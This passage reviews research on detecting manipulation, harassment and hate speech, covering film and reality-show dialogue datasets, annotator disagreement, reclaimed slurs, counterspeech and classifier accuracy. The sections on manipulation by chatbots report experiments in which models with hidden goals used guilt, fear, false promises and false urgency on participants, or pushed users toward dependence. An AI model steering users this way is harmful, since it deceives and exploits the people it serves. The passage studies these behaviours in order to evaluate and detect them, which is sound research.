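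*Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats manipulation as hidden influence. On this account, if a brother reminds his sister of a debt to get her to come to dinner, and she can see that he is doing this, he isn't manipulating her unless he is concealing something else, such as having also invited a cousin who wants to borrow money from her. A classifier would need to know his real purpose and how much of it she knew, and that information is probably in another conversation. One objection to this account is that people often recognise a guilt trip while it is happening, and it still seems manipulative.

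On another account, manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. "Corrupts" fits this case better, because the sister presumably weighed the exam against the debt before she answered. The philosopher Robert Noggle describes a manipulated person as in a "faulty mental state", which might be a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. If the brother spent a year nursing their mother while his sister was abroad, some guilt may be appropriate, but if he drove to the hospital once, he is asking her to feel much more guilt than she should. The classifier would need the family history and a standard for how much guilt is reasonable, and annotators may disagree about the standard even when they know the history.

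Michael Klenk (2022) argues that manipulation is "sometimes hidden, always careless". A manipulator chooses whatever method will get the result he wants, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. If a sister turns down her brother's invitation because she has an exam, and he suggests Sunday instead, he is responding to her reasons. If he tries flattery, then guilt, then "everyone else is coming", and stops as soon as one of them works, he probably isn't responding to her reasons. This account may be too broad, since a catchy advertising jingle would seem to count as manipulation.

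| Account | What decides the dinner case | Evidence a classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether he is concealing his purpose or his method | His real aim, and what she knew of it |
| Bypassing or corrupting reason | Whether her guilt is out of proportion | The family history, and a view of how much guilt is fair |
| Carelessness about reasons | Whether he would have used any line that worked | His other messages, especially after she objects |

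Whichever of these accounts a classifier uses, it cannot settle the case from the one message. A longer conversation helps most with detecting carelessness, because repeated changes of tactic are visible in the text, and least with detecting hidden aims.

Researchers who build datasets also have to define manipulation, and their definitions differ. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Its list of techniques includes "persuasion or seduction", which can consist of charm, emotional appeal or even logical reasoning if the aim is to lower someone's defences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) excludes persuasion by sound reasons and evidence, and counts only influence that deliberately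 bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) considers how hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness and how closely it is tailored to the person, and treats whether it is wrong as a separate question. A chatbot that secretly steers a lonely user towards seeing friends can count as manipulation under this last definition, but hardly under the one in *MentalManip*, because the chatbot's operator gains nothing. A model that had learned one project's definition perfectly would therefore still be marked wrong on some of another project's examples.

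### MentalManip and its film dialogues

Most work on detecting manipulation between people starts from MentalManip, a collection of 4,000 two-person dialogues from film scripts. Manipulation is fairly rare even in films, so Wang and colleagues filtered about 220,000 exchanges to find it. They searched for 175 phrases that advice websites attribute to manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive", and trained a small classifier to find likely cases, using 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative. When the researchers checked those 1,378 dialogues by hand, they agreed with GPT-4 on only 464.

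Seventeen college students then labelled the dialogues, with three students assigned to each. They recorded whether the dialogue contained manipulation and, if so, which of 11 techniques the manipulator used, whether there was a victim and which of five vulnerabilities the manipulator exploited. The techniques include denial, playing the victim, intimidation and shaming. Agreement on whether a dialogue contained manipulation was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. Wang and colleagues made two versions of the dataset, one with the majority label for all 4,000 dialogues and one with only the 2,915 on which all three annotators agreed. Later researchers have mostly used the unanimous version, so their results leave out the roughly one quarter of dialogues that people found hardest to judge.

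About 69% of the unanimous dialogues are manipulative, which makes accuracy a misleading score. These are the results on its 583 test dialogues:

| System | Manipulative, flagged | Manipulative, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot | 398 | 1 | 176 | 8 | 0.696 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 272 | 127 | 73 | 111 | 0.657 | 0.629 |
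| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 333 | 66 | 69 | 115 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| A program that always answers "yes" | 399 | 0 | 184 | 0 | 0.684 | 0.406 |

Llama-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, flagged 398 of the 399 manipulative dialogues, a recall of 0.997, but it also flagged 176 of the 184 harmless ones. Because it called 574 of the 583 dialogues manipulative, its accuracy of 0.696 is close to the 0.684 that a program would get by always answering "yes". GPT-4 Turbo has a lower accuracy than such a program, but it did distinguish some manipulative dialogues from harmless ones. Macro-F1 reflects this because it gives the two classes equal weight.

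Wang and colleagues asked the models, zero-shot, whether a dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation", without defining the term. The annotators had training and written instructions, so the prompt may explain part of the gap between people and models. The models also tended to treat swearing and general hostility as manipulation. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on existing collections of hate speech, offensive comments or posts about stress didn't help much, with a best accuracy of only 0.727. Fine-tuning on MentalManip itself raised accuracy to 0.768. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, reached 0.766 after the same training, so model size seems to have mattered less here than having the right examples.

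Identifying the technique was much harder. GPT-4 Turbo found seven in eight cases of playing the victim, but only about one in 18 of the dialogues it labelled that way contained it. Its intimidation labels were correct 48% of the time, perhaps because a veiled threat is easier to recognise from the words alone. Someone who describes a misfortune is playing the victim only if they are exaggerating it or using it to distract from something, and a short film extract rarely shows whether they are.

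### Attempts to do better

*Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested step-by-step reasoning with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Simply telling GPT-4o to reason first lowered its accuracy from 0.739 to 0.724. It put too much weight on how people spoke, treating fragmented or informal speech as a sign of manipulation, and it found manipulation in harmless disagreements. With reasoning steps that two students wrote for 42 examples, accuracy rose to 0.778 and macro-F1 rose from 0.617 to 0.750.

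That gain may rest on very few dialogues. The precision, recall, accuracy and macro-F1 published for both models when given worked examples are exactly what a test on 18 dialogues would produce. GPT-4o's scores match 10 manipulative dialogues caught and 1 missed, with 3 harmless dialogues wrongly flagged and 4 correctly passed. If the test was that small, one dialogue changes accuracy by more than five percentage points, which is more than the whole gain.

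Intent-aware prompting has better support. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, split the task into three requests to GPT-4:

1. The model reads the whole dialogue and summarises what the first person is trying to achieve.
2. It does the same for the second person.
3. It reads the dialogue again along with both summaries, and decides whether there is manipulation.

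On about 875 unanimously labelled MentalManip dialogues, the method reduced the number of manipulative dialogues that GPT-4 missed from 187 to 130, but increased false alarms from 96 to 110. Accuracy rose from 0.677 to 0.726. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave 159 misses and 101 false alarms. Two annotators checked the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues and found that 82% identified the right manipulator. Before discussing the dialogues, the annotators had agreed on who that was only 74% of the time.

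Intent-aware prompting catches more manipulation but raises more false alarms, and this trade-off looks much worse when manipulation is rare. Ma and colleagues consider the extra false alarms minor compared with the extra manipulation caught, which is true of their test, where more than two thirds of the dialogues are manipulative. But if a platform checked 10,000 conversations and 100 were manipulative, intent-aware prompting with the same error rates would catch about 9 more of the 100 and wrongly flag about 500 more harmless conversations. The real increase in false alarms would probably be smaller, because the harmless dialogues in MentalManip are ones that a filter had picked out as suspicious.

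Asking about intentions can also lead the model to invent an intention and reason from it, because a short dialogue often doesn't reveal what someone wants. If the model concludes that the brother wants to make his sister feel guilty, it has more or less decided whether the dialogue is manipulative before reaching the third request.

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-step method that starts from behaviour. The model first lists what each person says and does, noting where the two conflict, such as when someone sighs while agreeing. It then infers their attitudes from the list and names any manipulative technique. The paper also introduces MultiManip, a test set of 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. Five students labelled the conversations, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.429) was lower than for the films, although the two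 sets of dialogues differ too much for a direct comparison.

GPT-4o's accuracy at naming manipulation techniques in MultiManip rose from 0.27 with a simple prompt to 0.42 with the two-step method. Precision rose from 0.20 to 0.31, but recall fell from 0.31 to 0.20, so the model made fewer false accusations but missed more of the techniques present. The reported F1 of 0.37 is higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible if all three are averages of the same kind, so it is safer to ignore it. On MentalManip, the two-step method scored 0.45, compared with 0.35 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

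### The trouble with staged dialogue

All these results depend on conversations that somebody wrote or edited for an audience. A screenwriter usually wants viewers to notice that a character is being manipulative, even if the victim doesn't, so scripts tend to include cues that real messages lack. The search for stock phrases probably makes the manipulation in MentalManip even more obvious, since it favours speakers who sound like the manipulators described in advice columns.

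The speakers in *Survivor* are at least unscripted, but they are competing for a prize in a game where everyone expects to be deceived and lying about a vote is good play. It is hard to know what this teaches a model about a carer who gradually persuades an elderly man to change his will. That may take months of messages that are each kind on their own, while the average MentalManip dialogue has between six and seven turns.

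The annotators' comments add to these doubts. Some recognised famous films and already knew who the villain was. Some found dialogues in which the speakers were manipulating each other, which made it hard to pick out a victim. After long sessions, they began to see manipulation everywhere, much as the models did. Nobody could check their answers against what the speakers intended or how the listeners were affected, because the characters are fictional.

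Researchers who study chatbots can get closer to real use. *ChatbotManip* (2025), by Contro, Deol and colleagues, covers eight manipulation strategies in everyday chatbot conversations. According to Shen and colleagues, the study found that manipulation often appeared even under apparently harmless instructions. But language models generated the dialogues, so they are staged in a different way. Two more recent studies used real people.

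### Manipulation by a chatbot

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment choice or a health supplement choice, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges or read cards with one-sided arguments, and gave their opinion again. Afterwards they could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

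The model always had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. For one group, the researchers also instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or make things up.

With outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, the team chose eight cues to look for in the model's replies. The examples here are invented ones about a proposed railway:

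| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "Your grandchildren will be the ones who suffer for your choice." |
| Appeal to fear | "Without the line, this town will be dead in five years." |
| Othering and maligning | "The people against it just hate anyone from the city." |
| Doubt in the environment | "You can't believe anything the papers print about this." |
| Doubt in the user's perception | "I don't think you remember how bad the old trains were." |
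| False promise | "Support it and your fares will halve." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else on your street has signed." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have to decide tonight." |

A list like this gives a classifier specific things to search for, so it doesn't have to settle what manipulation is. Applying the list still requires facts, because the definitions depend on whether a danger is exaggerated, a promise is unlikely to come true or a deadline isn't real. For example, "You have to decide tonight" is useful information if the council votes tomorrow morning.

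A language model judged whether the cues were present, and it did well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. On clear positive and negative examples labelled by two to five professors, its accuracy was 0.948, its precision 0.928 and its recall 0.938. The team then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which excluded the obviously harmless replies. On this set, the judge's accuracy was 0.573 and its precision 0.699, measured against the labels of two people who worked from written definitions.

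Domain experts also labelled a small number of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha between the experts and the judge was 0.15, and between the experts and laypeople it was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of the cues than the laypeople have. But 0.15 is very low, and they don't report how well the experts agreed with one another. If the experts' own agreement was around 0.2, the judge was doing about as well as anyone could, but if it was 0.7, the judge was missing most of what the experts saw.

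The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues. These rates cover only the policy conversations, because the team had validated the judge on those. Given the judge's performance on hard cases, the large gap between the two rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

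### Cues and effects

More cues did not reliably produce more influence. The published counts and odds ratios give these shares of participants who began on the other side and moved across the midpoint of the scale:

| Subject | After reading cards | After chatting, model given only a goal | After chatting, model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
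| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instruction to manipulate made cues more than three times as common, but the difference between 46% and 49% is not statistically significant. The difference in finance isn't significant either. In health, the manipulative version changed more minds than either alternative, and in finance it was better at strengthening opinions people already held. The team didn't count cues in those two subjects, so it isn't certain that the cues were responsible.

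Individual cues also had mixed associations. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned a group or raised doubts about their sources of information. The model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that fear puts people off. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

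This experiment measures influence, which is broader than manipulation. It counts participants who changed sides the same way whether the model explained a policy well or frightened them.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between tactics and effects in more ordinary conversations. They had 1,035 people in the UK and the US ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing or privacy. In most conversations the model had a hidden aim, either beneficial or harmful (such as making the user more dependent on it). Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

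The researchers then ran detection prompts from earlier projects on all the conversations. The MentalManip prompt's answers had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far people's beliefs moved. Of the nine measures they tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, and it was weak (0.14). The researchers also gave four models the conversation and the person's first belief rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. So the text contains some information about effects on beliefs, but prompting a model to detect manipulative language doesn't extract it.

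A policy has to specify whether it prohibits attempts to manipulate or the effects of manipulation. A rule against attempts suits most moderation, since a guilt trip that fails is still an attempt, and cues in the conversation are evidence of it. Enforcing a rule against effects requires information about what happened to the person. The European Union's AI Act is closer to a rule against effects, because its ban on manipulative techniques applies only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. A classifier that counts cues can't establish whether such harm occurred or was likely.

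### Differences between countries

The effects also varied by country. Akbulut and colleagues compared India, the UK and the US on four outcomes in each of the three subjects, and found a significant difference between at least two countries in all 12 cases. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, although fewer of them had strengthened their opinions. On policy, American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their opinions and to donate.

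The comparisons between countries pool all participants, including those who only read cards, so they may reflect how readily people sign petitions in general and not how they respond to a manipulative chatbot. Indian participants also discussed different policies, such as farm subsidies. The safest conclusion is that a developer can't assume a chatbot tested in Britain will have the same influence in India. The study doesn't show whether Indian and British readers would recognise the same cues as manipulative, which matters more for a classifier.

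### How far judges can be trusted

Agreement on manipulation is moderate at best, even among trained people reading complete conversations. In Shen and colleagues' study, two annotators rated 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. When they named the tactic in each of 98 turns, alpha was 0.47. Ratings from a language model given the same instructions correlated with the human ratings at 0.57. These samples are small, but the figures are close to those for MentalManip's film dialogues, so the moderate agreement there was probably not just a result of using fiction.

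*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) used a much larger sample. The researchers put 13 models through 1,000 scenarios and had GPT-4o score every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two people scoring each. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, so the researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread. The correlation between the rescaled scores and the judge's was 0.459. Rescaling is a reasonable way to deal with harsh and lenient annotators, but it also removes any disagreement about how much manipulation there was overall. The result therefore supports using the judge to rank conversations roughly more than it supports the scores themselves.

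The judge is instructed not to give a zero lightly and to identify as many strategies as possible in each turn, which makes high scores more likely. The models under test had a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, well above the other nine. These scores are better evidence of how the models behave under those conditions than of how often they manipulate people who ask for ordinary advice.

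Yue and colleagues also report a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) between the total manipulation score and the user's resistance, across models and types of scenario. This seems to contradict the studies with real participants, but the "user" was GPT-4o playing a part, instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the other model targeted its weaknesses. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance. Simulated users can also change the manipulator's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of replies with cues more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% with manipulative instructions and from 8.8% to 22.3% without.

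Shen and colleagues' annotators agreed best when rating how strongly the chatbot was pursuing its hidden aim. They reached an alpha of 0.80, presumably because they knew what the aim was and could look for it. A company that checks its own chatbot is in the same position, because it has the chatbot's instructions. It can give them to the classifier along with the conversation and ask whether the replies served a purpose that the user didn't know about. Nobody has such a record for messages between two people. A classifier can reasonably flag a guilt trip or a false deadline in those messages, but it should be able to answer that there isn't enough information to call the sender a manipulator.

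## Recognising harassment and hate when meaning depends on who is speaking

A message can be friendly or abusive depending on facts that don't appear in it. For harassment and hate speech, these are the facts that most often change the label:

| Fact | Message | Harmless when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's group | "Look at all these queers" | A gay man posts it while marching at Pride with friends | A man who has come to heckle posts it from the same march |
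| The relationship | "I know where you live" | A friend is offering her a lift home | It comes from the ex-husband she moved away from |
| Earlier messages | "I'd pay to see that" | It answers news of a concert | It answers a threat to beat someone up |
| Repetition | "Good morning" | A colleague sends it once | A man sends it for the ninetieth time since she asked him to stop |
| Coordination | "Have you apologised yet?" | One reader asks | 200 accounts ask within an hour |

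A platform's records usually cover earlier messages, repetition and the number of accounts. They include some information about relationships, such as whether one person has blocked the other, but they rarely include the speaker's group.

### Campaigns of mild messages

Suppose a teacher posts that her school should stop setting homework. Someone with 50,000 followers shares the post and adds "Maybe ask her about this". Over the next hour, 200 people send her one message each, such as "Have you apologised yet?" or "Parents are watching you", so she gets one every 18 seconds on average. A classifier that reads one message at a time might give each a harassment score of 0.05. If the platform acts only on scores above 0.8, it does nothing, and each of the 200 decisions is defensible because any one of these messages on its own would be ordinary rudeness.

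A more accurate classifier would not help, because no single message amounts to harassment. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch all 200 messages, along with every other mildly rude message on the platform. If 3% of a million daily messages score that high, moderators would have 30,000 flags to read a day. The earlier rule against unwanted contact allows two messages within 30 days of a request to stop, so it also fails, because nobody writes to her twice. Missing facts like these may be one reason CoPE did worse on harassment than on other harms.

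A classifier needs the whole hour of messages to the teacher to detect the campaign, along with the number of senders, how many had written to her before and when the first post appeared. Messages from 200 strangers in an hour are easy to notice if she normally hears from three. But a councillor who has just voted to close a library might get as many from constituents who are entitled to complain. The policy therefore has to state whether it matters that somebody organised the messages, and how much more criticism a public official should expect. The policy also needs a suitable penalty. Most of the 200 people who wrote to the teacher did nothing to justify a suspension, so it makes more sense to limit messages from strangers for a day and review the account that directed people to her.

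### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes reclaim a slur used against them by using it among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Reclamation makes the speaker's group matter more than in most moderation decisions. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, examines how members of the targeted communities judge posts containing these slurs. Twenty-one annotators labelled 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word. Each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they labelled. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the annotators probably knew more about AI than most members of their communities.

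The annotators agreed very little. Across all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The highest alpha for any one question was 0.33, on whether the b-word was derogatory. When a post joked that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", one annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. In interviews, annotators described very different personal histories with the words. Hiring annotators from the right community is therefore not enough to produce one reliable label, especially with only six to nine people per slur.

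Agreement isn't always this low. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs, for which five native speakers labelled each post. Alpha was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The Italian posts may have been easier to label because some words were reclaimed almost every time they appeared and others almost never. "Trans", which is not really a slur, appeared in 456 of the Italian test posts and was reclaimed in only five.

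*IYKYK* also compared its annotators' judgments with scores from Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that is being phased out. For each post, the researchers measured the gap between the service's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported as hate speech. The average gap was 0.30 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.22 when they assumed an outsider. For posts containing the n-word, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14, so the service's scores roughly matched the judgments of Black annotators who assumed that the author wasn't Black. The service never scored a post containing the n-word below 0.40, and one of the posts it misjudged paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname.

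*SLAyiNG* (2025) cites a result from Dorn and colleagues, who tested the toxicity classifier Detoxify on posts containing reclaimed queer slurs. Its F1 score was 0.59 on posts by people outside the group the slurs target, but only 0.25 on posts by members of that group. Part of the gap may come from a difference in how many posts in each set were toxic.

Language models from 2024 and earlier were not much better. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on the *IYKYK* posts, including GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority on whether a use was reclaimed ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been correct for about 59% of the posts, and only two systems, both with extra definitions in the prompt, were more accurate than that. WildGuard, a safety model designed for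 requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post.

These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are, because they rely on majority labels, which mean little when annotators barely agree. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the group, but the published description of the models' task doesn't include that assumption.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved four systems and made two worse. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy included a sentence exempting reclaimed language, mainly because the model became more lenient. The average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Even with a definition explaining that the speaker matters, a model still needs information about who the speaker is.

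### Using a slur and mentioning it

Someone who writes "Women are too emotional to vote" is using those words to make a claim, while someone who writes "My uncle said women are too emotional to vote, then cried at the football" is mentioning them. Philosophers call this the use-mention distinction. It matters for counterspeech, speech that answers hateful or false claims, because it is difficult to answer a claim without repeating some of it.

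In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell using a hateful or false statement from mentioning it in a reply. They used pairs of texts, each made up of such a statement and a reply to it. The replies to hate came from human experts. GPT-4, a 2023 model, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked whether a text was harmful, it labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate as hate speech and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had read correctly.

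GPT-4 flagged replies more often when they contained quotation marks, even though the marks should make it obvious that the writer is repeating someone else's words. On misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25% of replies with quotation marks and 10% of those without. One possible explanation is that people quote the worst phrases word for word to distance themselves from them. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12% of replies that defended Jewish people, compared with about 1% of those that defended women.

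Gligorić and colleagues then taught GPT-4 the distinction in the prompt. They defined it, explained that mentioning hateful words doesn't make a text hateful, gave examples and asked the model to decide between use and mention before choosing a label. These were the results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to hate wrongly flagged | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Hate speech caught | 80.0% | 77.6% |
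| Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Misinformation caught | 92.0% | 89.6% |

The first figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the same approach also helped GPT-3.5. Most platforms would probably accept catching slightly less harmful content.

An exemption for mentions creates a loophole, because people can present their own views as someone else's. Someone who writes "I'm only repeating what everyone says about them" is mentioning a prejudice but also passing it on. A policy can reduce the problem by exempting a quoted slur only when the writer is reporting, discussing or opposing it. This still requires judging the writer's attitude, but the rest of the message will often reveal it.

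### What newer models get right

HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, includes counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three older open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, wrongly flagged between 77% and 94% of the HateCheck counterspeech that quotes hate. Llama 3 also flagged 71% of the reclaimed slurs.

Newer models do far better on the test as a whole. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran it in September 2026 on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95. With scores that high, they are unlikely to misclassify counterspeech as often as the older models did. They still wrongly flag some reclaimed slurs. The models flagged harmless sentences about some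 groups more than others, mostly because the test includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences with only the group changed.

In the same comparison, Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In their output, the models often classed a phrase like "women like you" as dislike of one individual, although they classed the same phrase about trans people as an attack on a group. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

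HateCheck also makes classification easier in one respect. Each sentence was written to illustrate a particular point, so the words usually contain enough information to choose the label. A model can score 0.95 on it and still lack the information to determine whether the man posting from the Pride march is marching or heckling.

### Implicit and coded hate

Hate speech doesn't always contain slurs. For example, "Funny how the shop only gets robbed when they're in town" implies that a group are thieves. Coded hate gives an innocent word a second meaning. If members of a forum agree to call immigrants "tourists", then "Someone should do something about the tourists" may be a threat on that forum, even though it would be an ordinary complaint about tourism elsewhere.

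*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on several collections of posts. ToxiGen consists of mostly implicit statements written by a language model, while the hate in Civil Comments is more explicit:

| Service | Implicit hate missed | Explicit hate missed | Harmless Civil Comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 8% | 8% |
| Google | 36% | 2% | 58% |
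| Microsoft | 64% | 28% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 26% | 17% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 21% | 3% |

Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's low miss rates are less impressive because it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33% is inconsistent with its published accuracy, which implies a miss rate of about 54%. The companies may have improved these services in the two years since the test, and its artificial statements may be harder or easier to classify than real ones. But the services also missed between 22% and 55% of the hate in a collection of real posts with implied stereotypes.

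Coded hate is hard to recognise partly because moderators may not know the code. Once they learn what "tourists" means on a particular forum, the platform can add the word to its policy, although users may then choose another. The rule also has to allow real complaints about tourists, so the classifier needs to know where the post appeared and what came before it.

### Adding the conversation

The obvious way to supply missing facts is to add them to the input. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, had annotators label Reddit comments as hate, counterspeech or neutral, with and without the preceding comment. Seeing the preceding comment changed the annotators' judgement on most comments, and classifiers also improved significantly when given it.

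*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews other experiments that added context, which had mixed results. In one, adding usernames and news article titles raised F1 by 5 points. In another, which identified the targets of hate, adding previous replies raised it by 6. In a third, adding article titles and earlier comments raised it by 2 points when the model only had to detect hate, and by 6 when it had to name the type. In others, extra context made almost no difference or reduced performance.

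In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 7,388 pairs of English and Danish comments, giving each model either the reply alone or the reply with the comment it answered. The added context hardly helped. The best model's average F1 rose from 81.6% to 82.0%, and another model lost 2 points. On hateful replies, the best model's score rose from 0.65 to 0.67, but a third model's fell from 0.55 to 0.37.

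One explanation is that most hateful replies are recognisable without the earlier comment. "You are simply an idiot" is rude whatever it answers. But the models also had to judge whether each reply agreed with the comment before it, which depends on that comment by definition. On that task, the best model's F1 rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. These small models probably used the context poorly, so the result doesn't show that context is unimportant or that a large language model would gain as little from it.

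The kind of context a developer adds also matters. One earlier comment may explain a sarcastic reply, but it won't show that the sender has written 90 times. For that, a count of messages since the recipient asked the sender to stop would be more useful than a long transcript, and would take much less computation to process.

### Adding the speaker

The MultiPRIDE competition tested the effect of speaker information by giving teams the posters' profile biographies for the Italian and Spanish posts. Of the 24 systems entered both with and without biographies, 15 did worse with them. The largest gain in macro-F1 was 0.03 and the largest loss was 0.15. Some teams attributed the losses to biographies that contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid". Most of the systems were small fine-tuned models, and a stronger model might have ignored such uninformative biographies.

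Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to extract a more specific signal from each tweet and biography. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ+ community, then trained one part of their classifier on those judgements. On their development data, the classifier had a slightly lower macro-F1 than an ordinary model: 0.88 compared with 0.90 for Italian, and 0.64 compared with 0.67 for Spanish. Neither difference was statistically significant. One author in the Spanish data cheerfully reclaimed a slur in a tweet, but their biography mentioned only that they were an architect in Popayán, Colombia.

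Platforms would have good reasons to avoid such guesses even if they improved accuracy. A platform that infers which users are gay creates a sensitive record that they never agreed to, and a leak or court order could expose those users. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and state in their code's documentation that nobody should use it to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity. The guesses would also be least reliable for people who keep their identity private, and a harasser could easily mislead the system by adding a rainbow flag to his profile.

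Stereotyping is a risk even when the speaker's identity is known. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same jokes with the speaker and listener swapped. The models judged the intent malicious 73.1% of the time when a White speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, and 44.3% of the time when the roles were reversed. They rarely used the option to answer that they were uncertain.

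Kim and colleagues don't argue for treating all speakers identically, and some difference is reasonable because a reclaimed word means different things from different people. But neither person in that example belonged to the group the joke was about. The models seem to have treated race as evidence of malice, which would be unfair to White users and could also leave Chinese users less protected from Black speakers' jokes.

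The best argument for using a speaker's identity is that ignoring it isn't neutral. Perspective API had no information about who wrote the n-word posts, and its scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders than for Black writers. A platform that bans the word for everyone will remove many posts by Black users talking to their friends.

A platform can avoid much of this problem by basing its rule on how a speaker uses a slur. The *IYKYK* annotators tended to make the same reporting decision about derogatory posts whether they imagined the speaker as an insider or an outsider, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. A rule could therefore prohibit using a slur to demean someone, but allow people to apply it to themselves or use it with friends who use it back. The classifier would need to see the conversation, but would not have to guess anyone's race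 or sexuality. It could take into account any identity the speaker mentions there, without looking further. This rule would miss some outsiders who use a slur in a friendly tone that its targets would resent, but those targets could still report them. Missing some of these posts seems less harmful than keeping a list of which users are probably gay.

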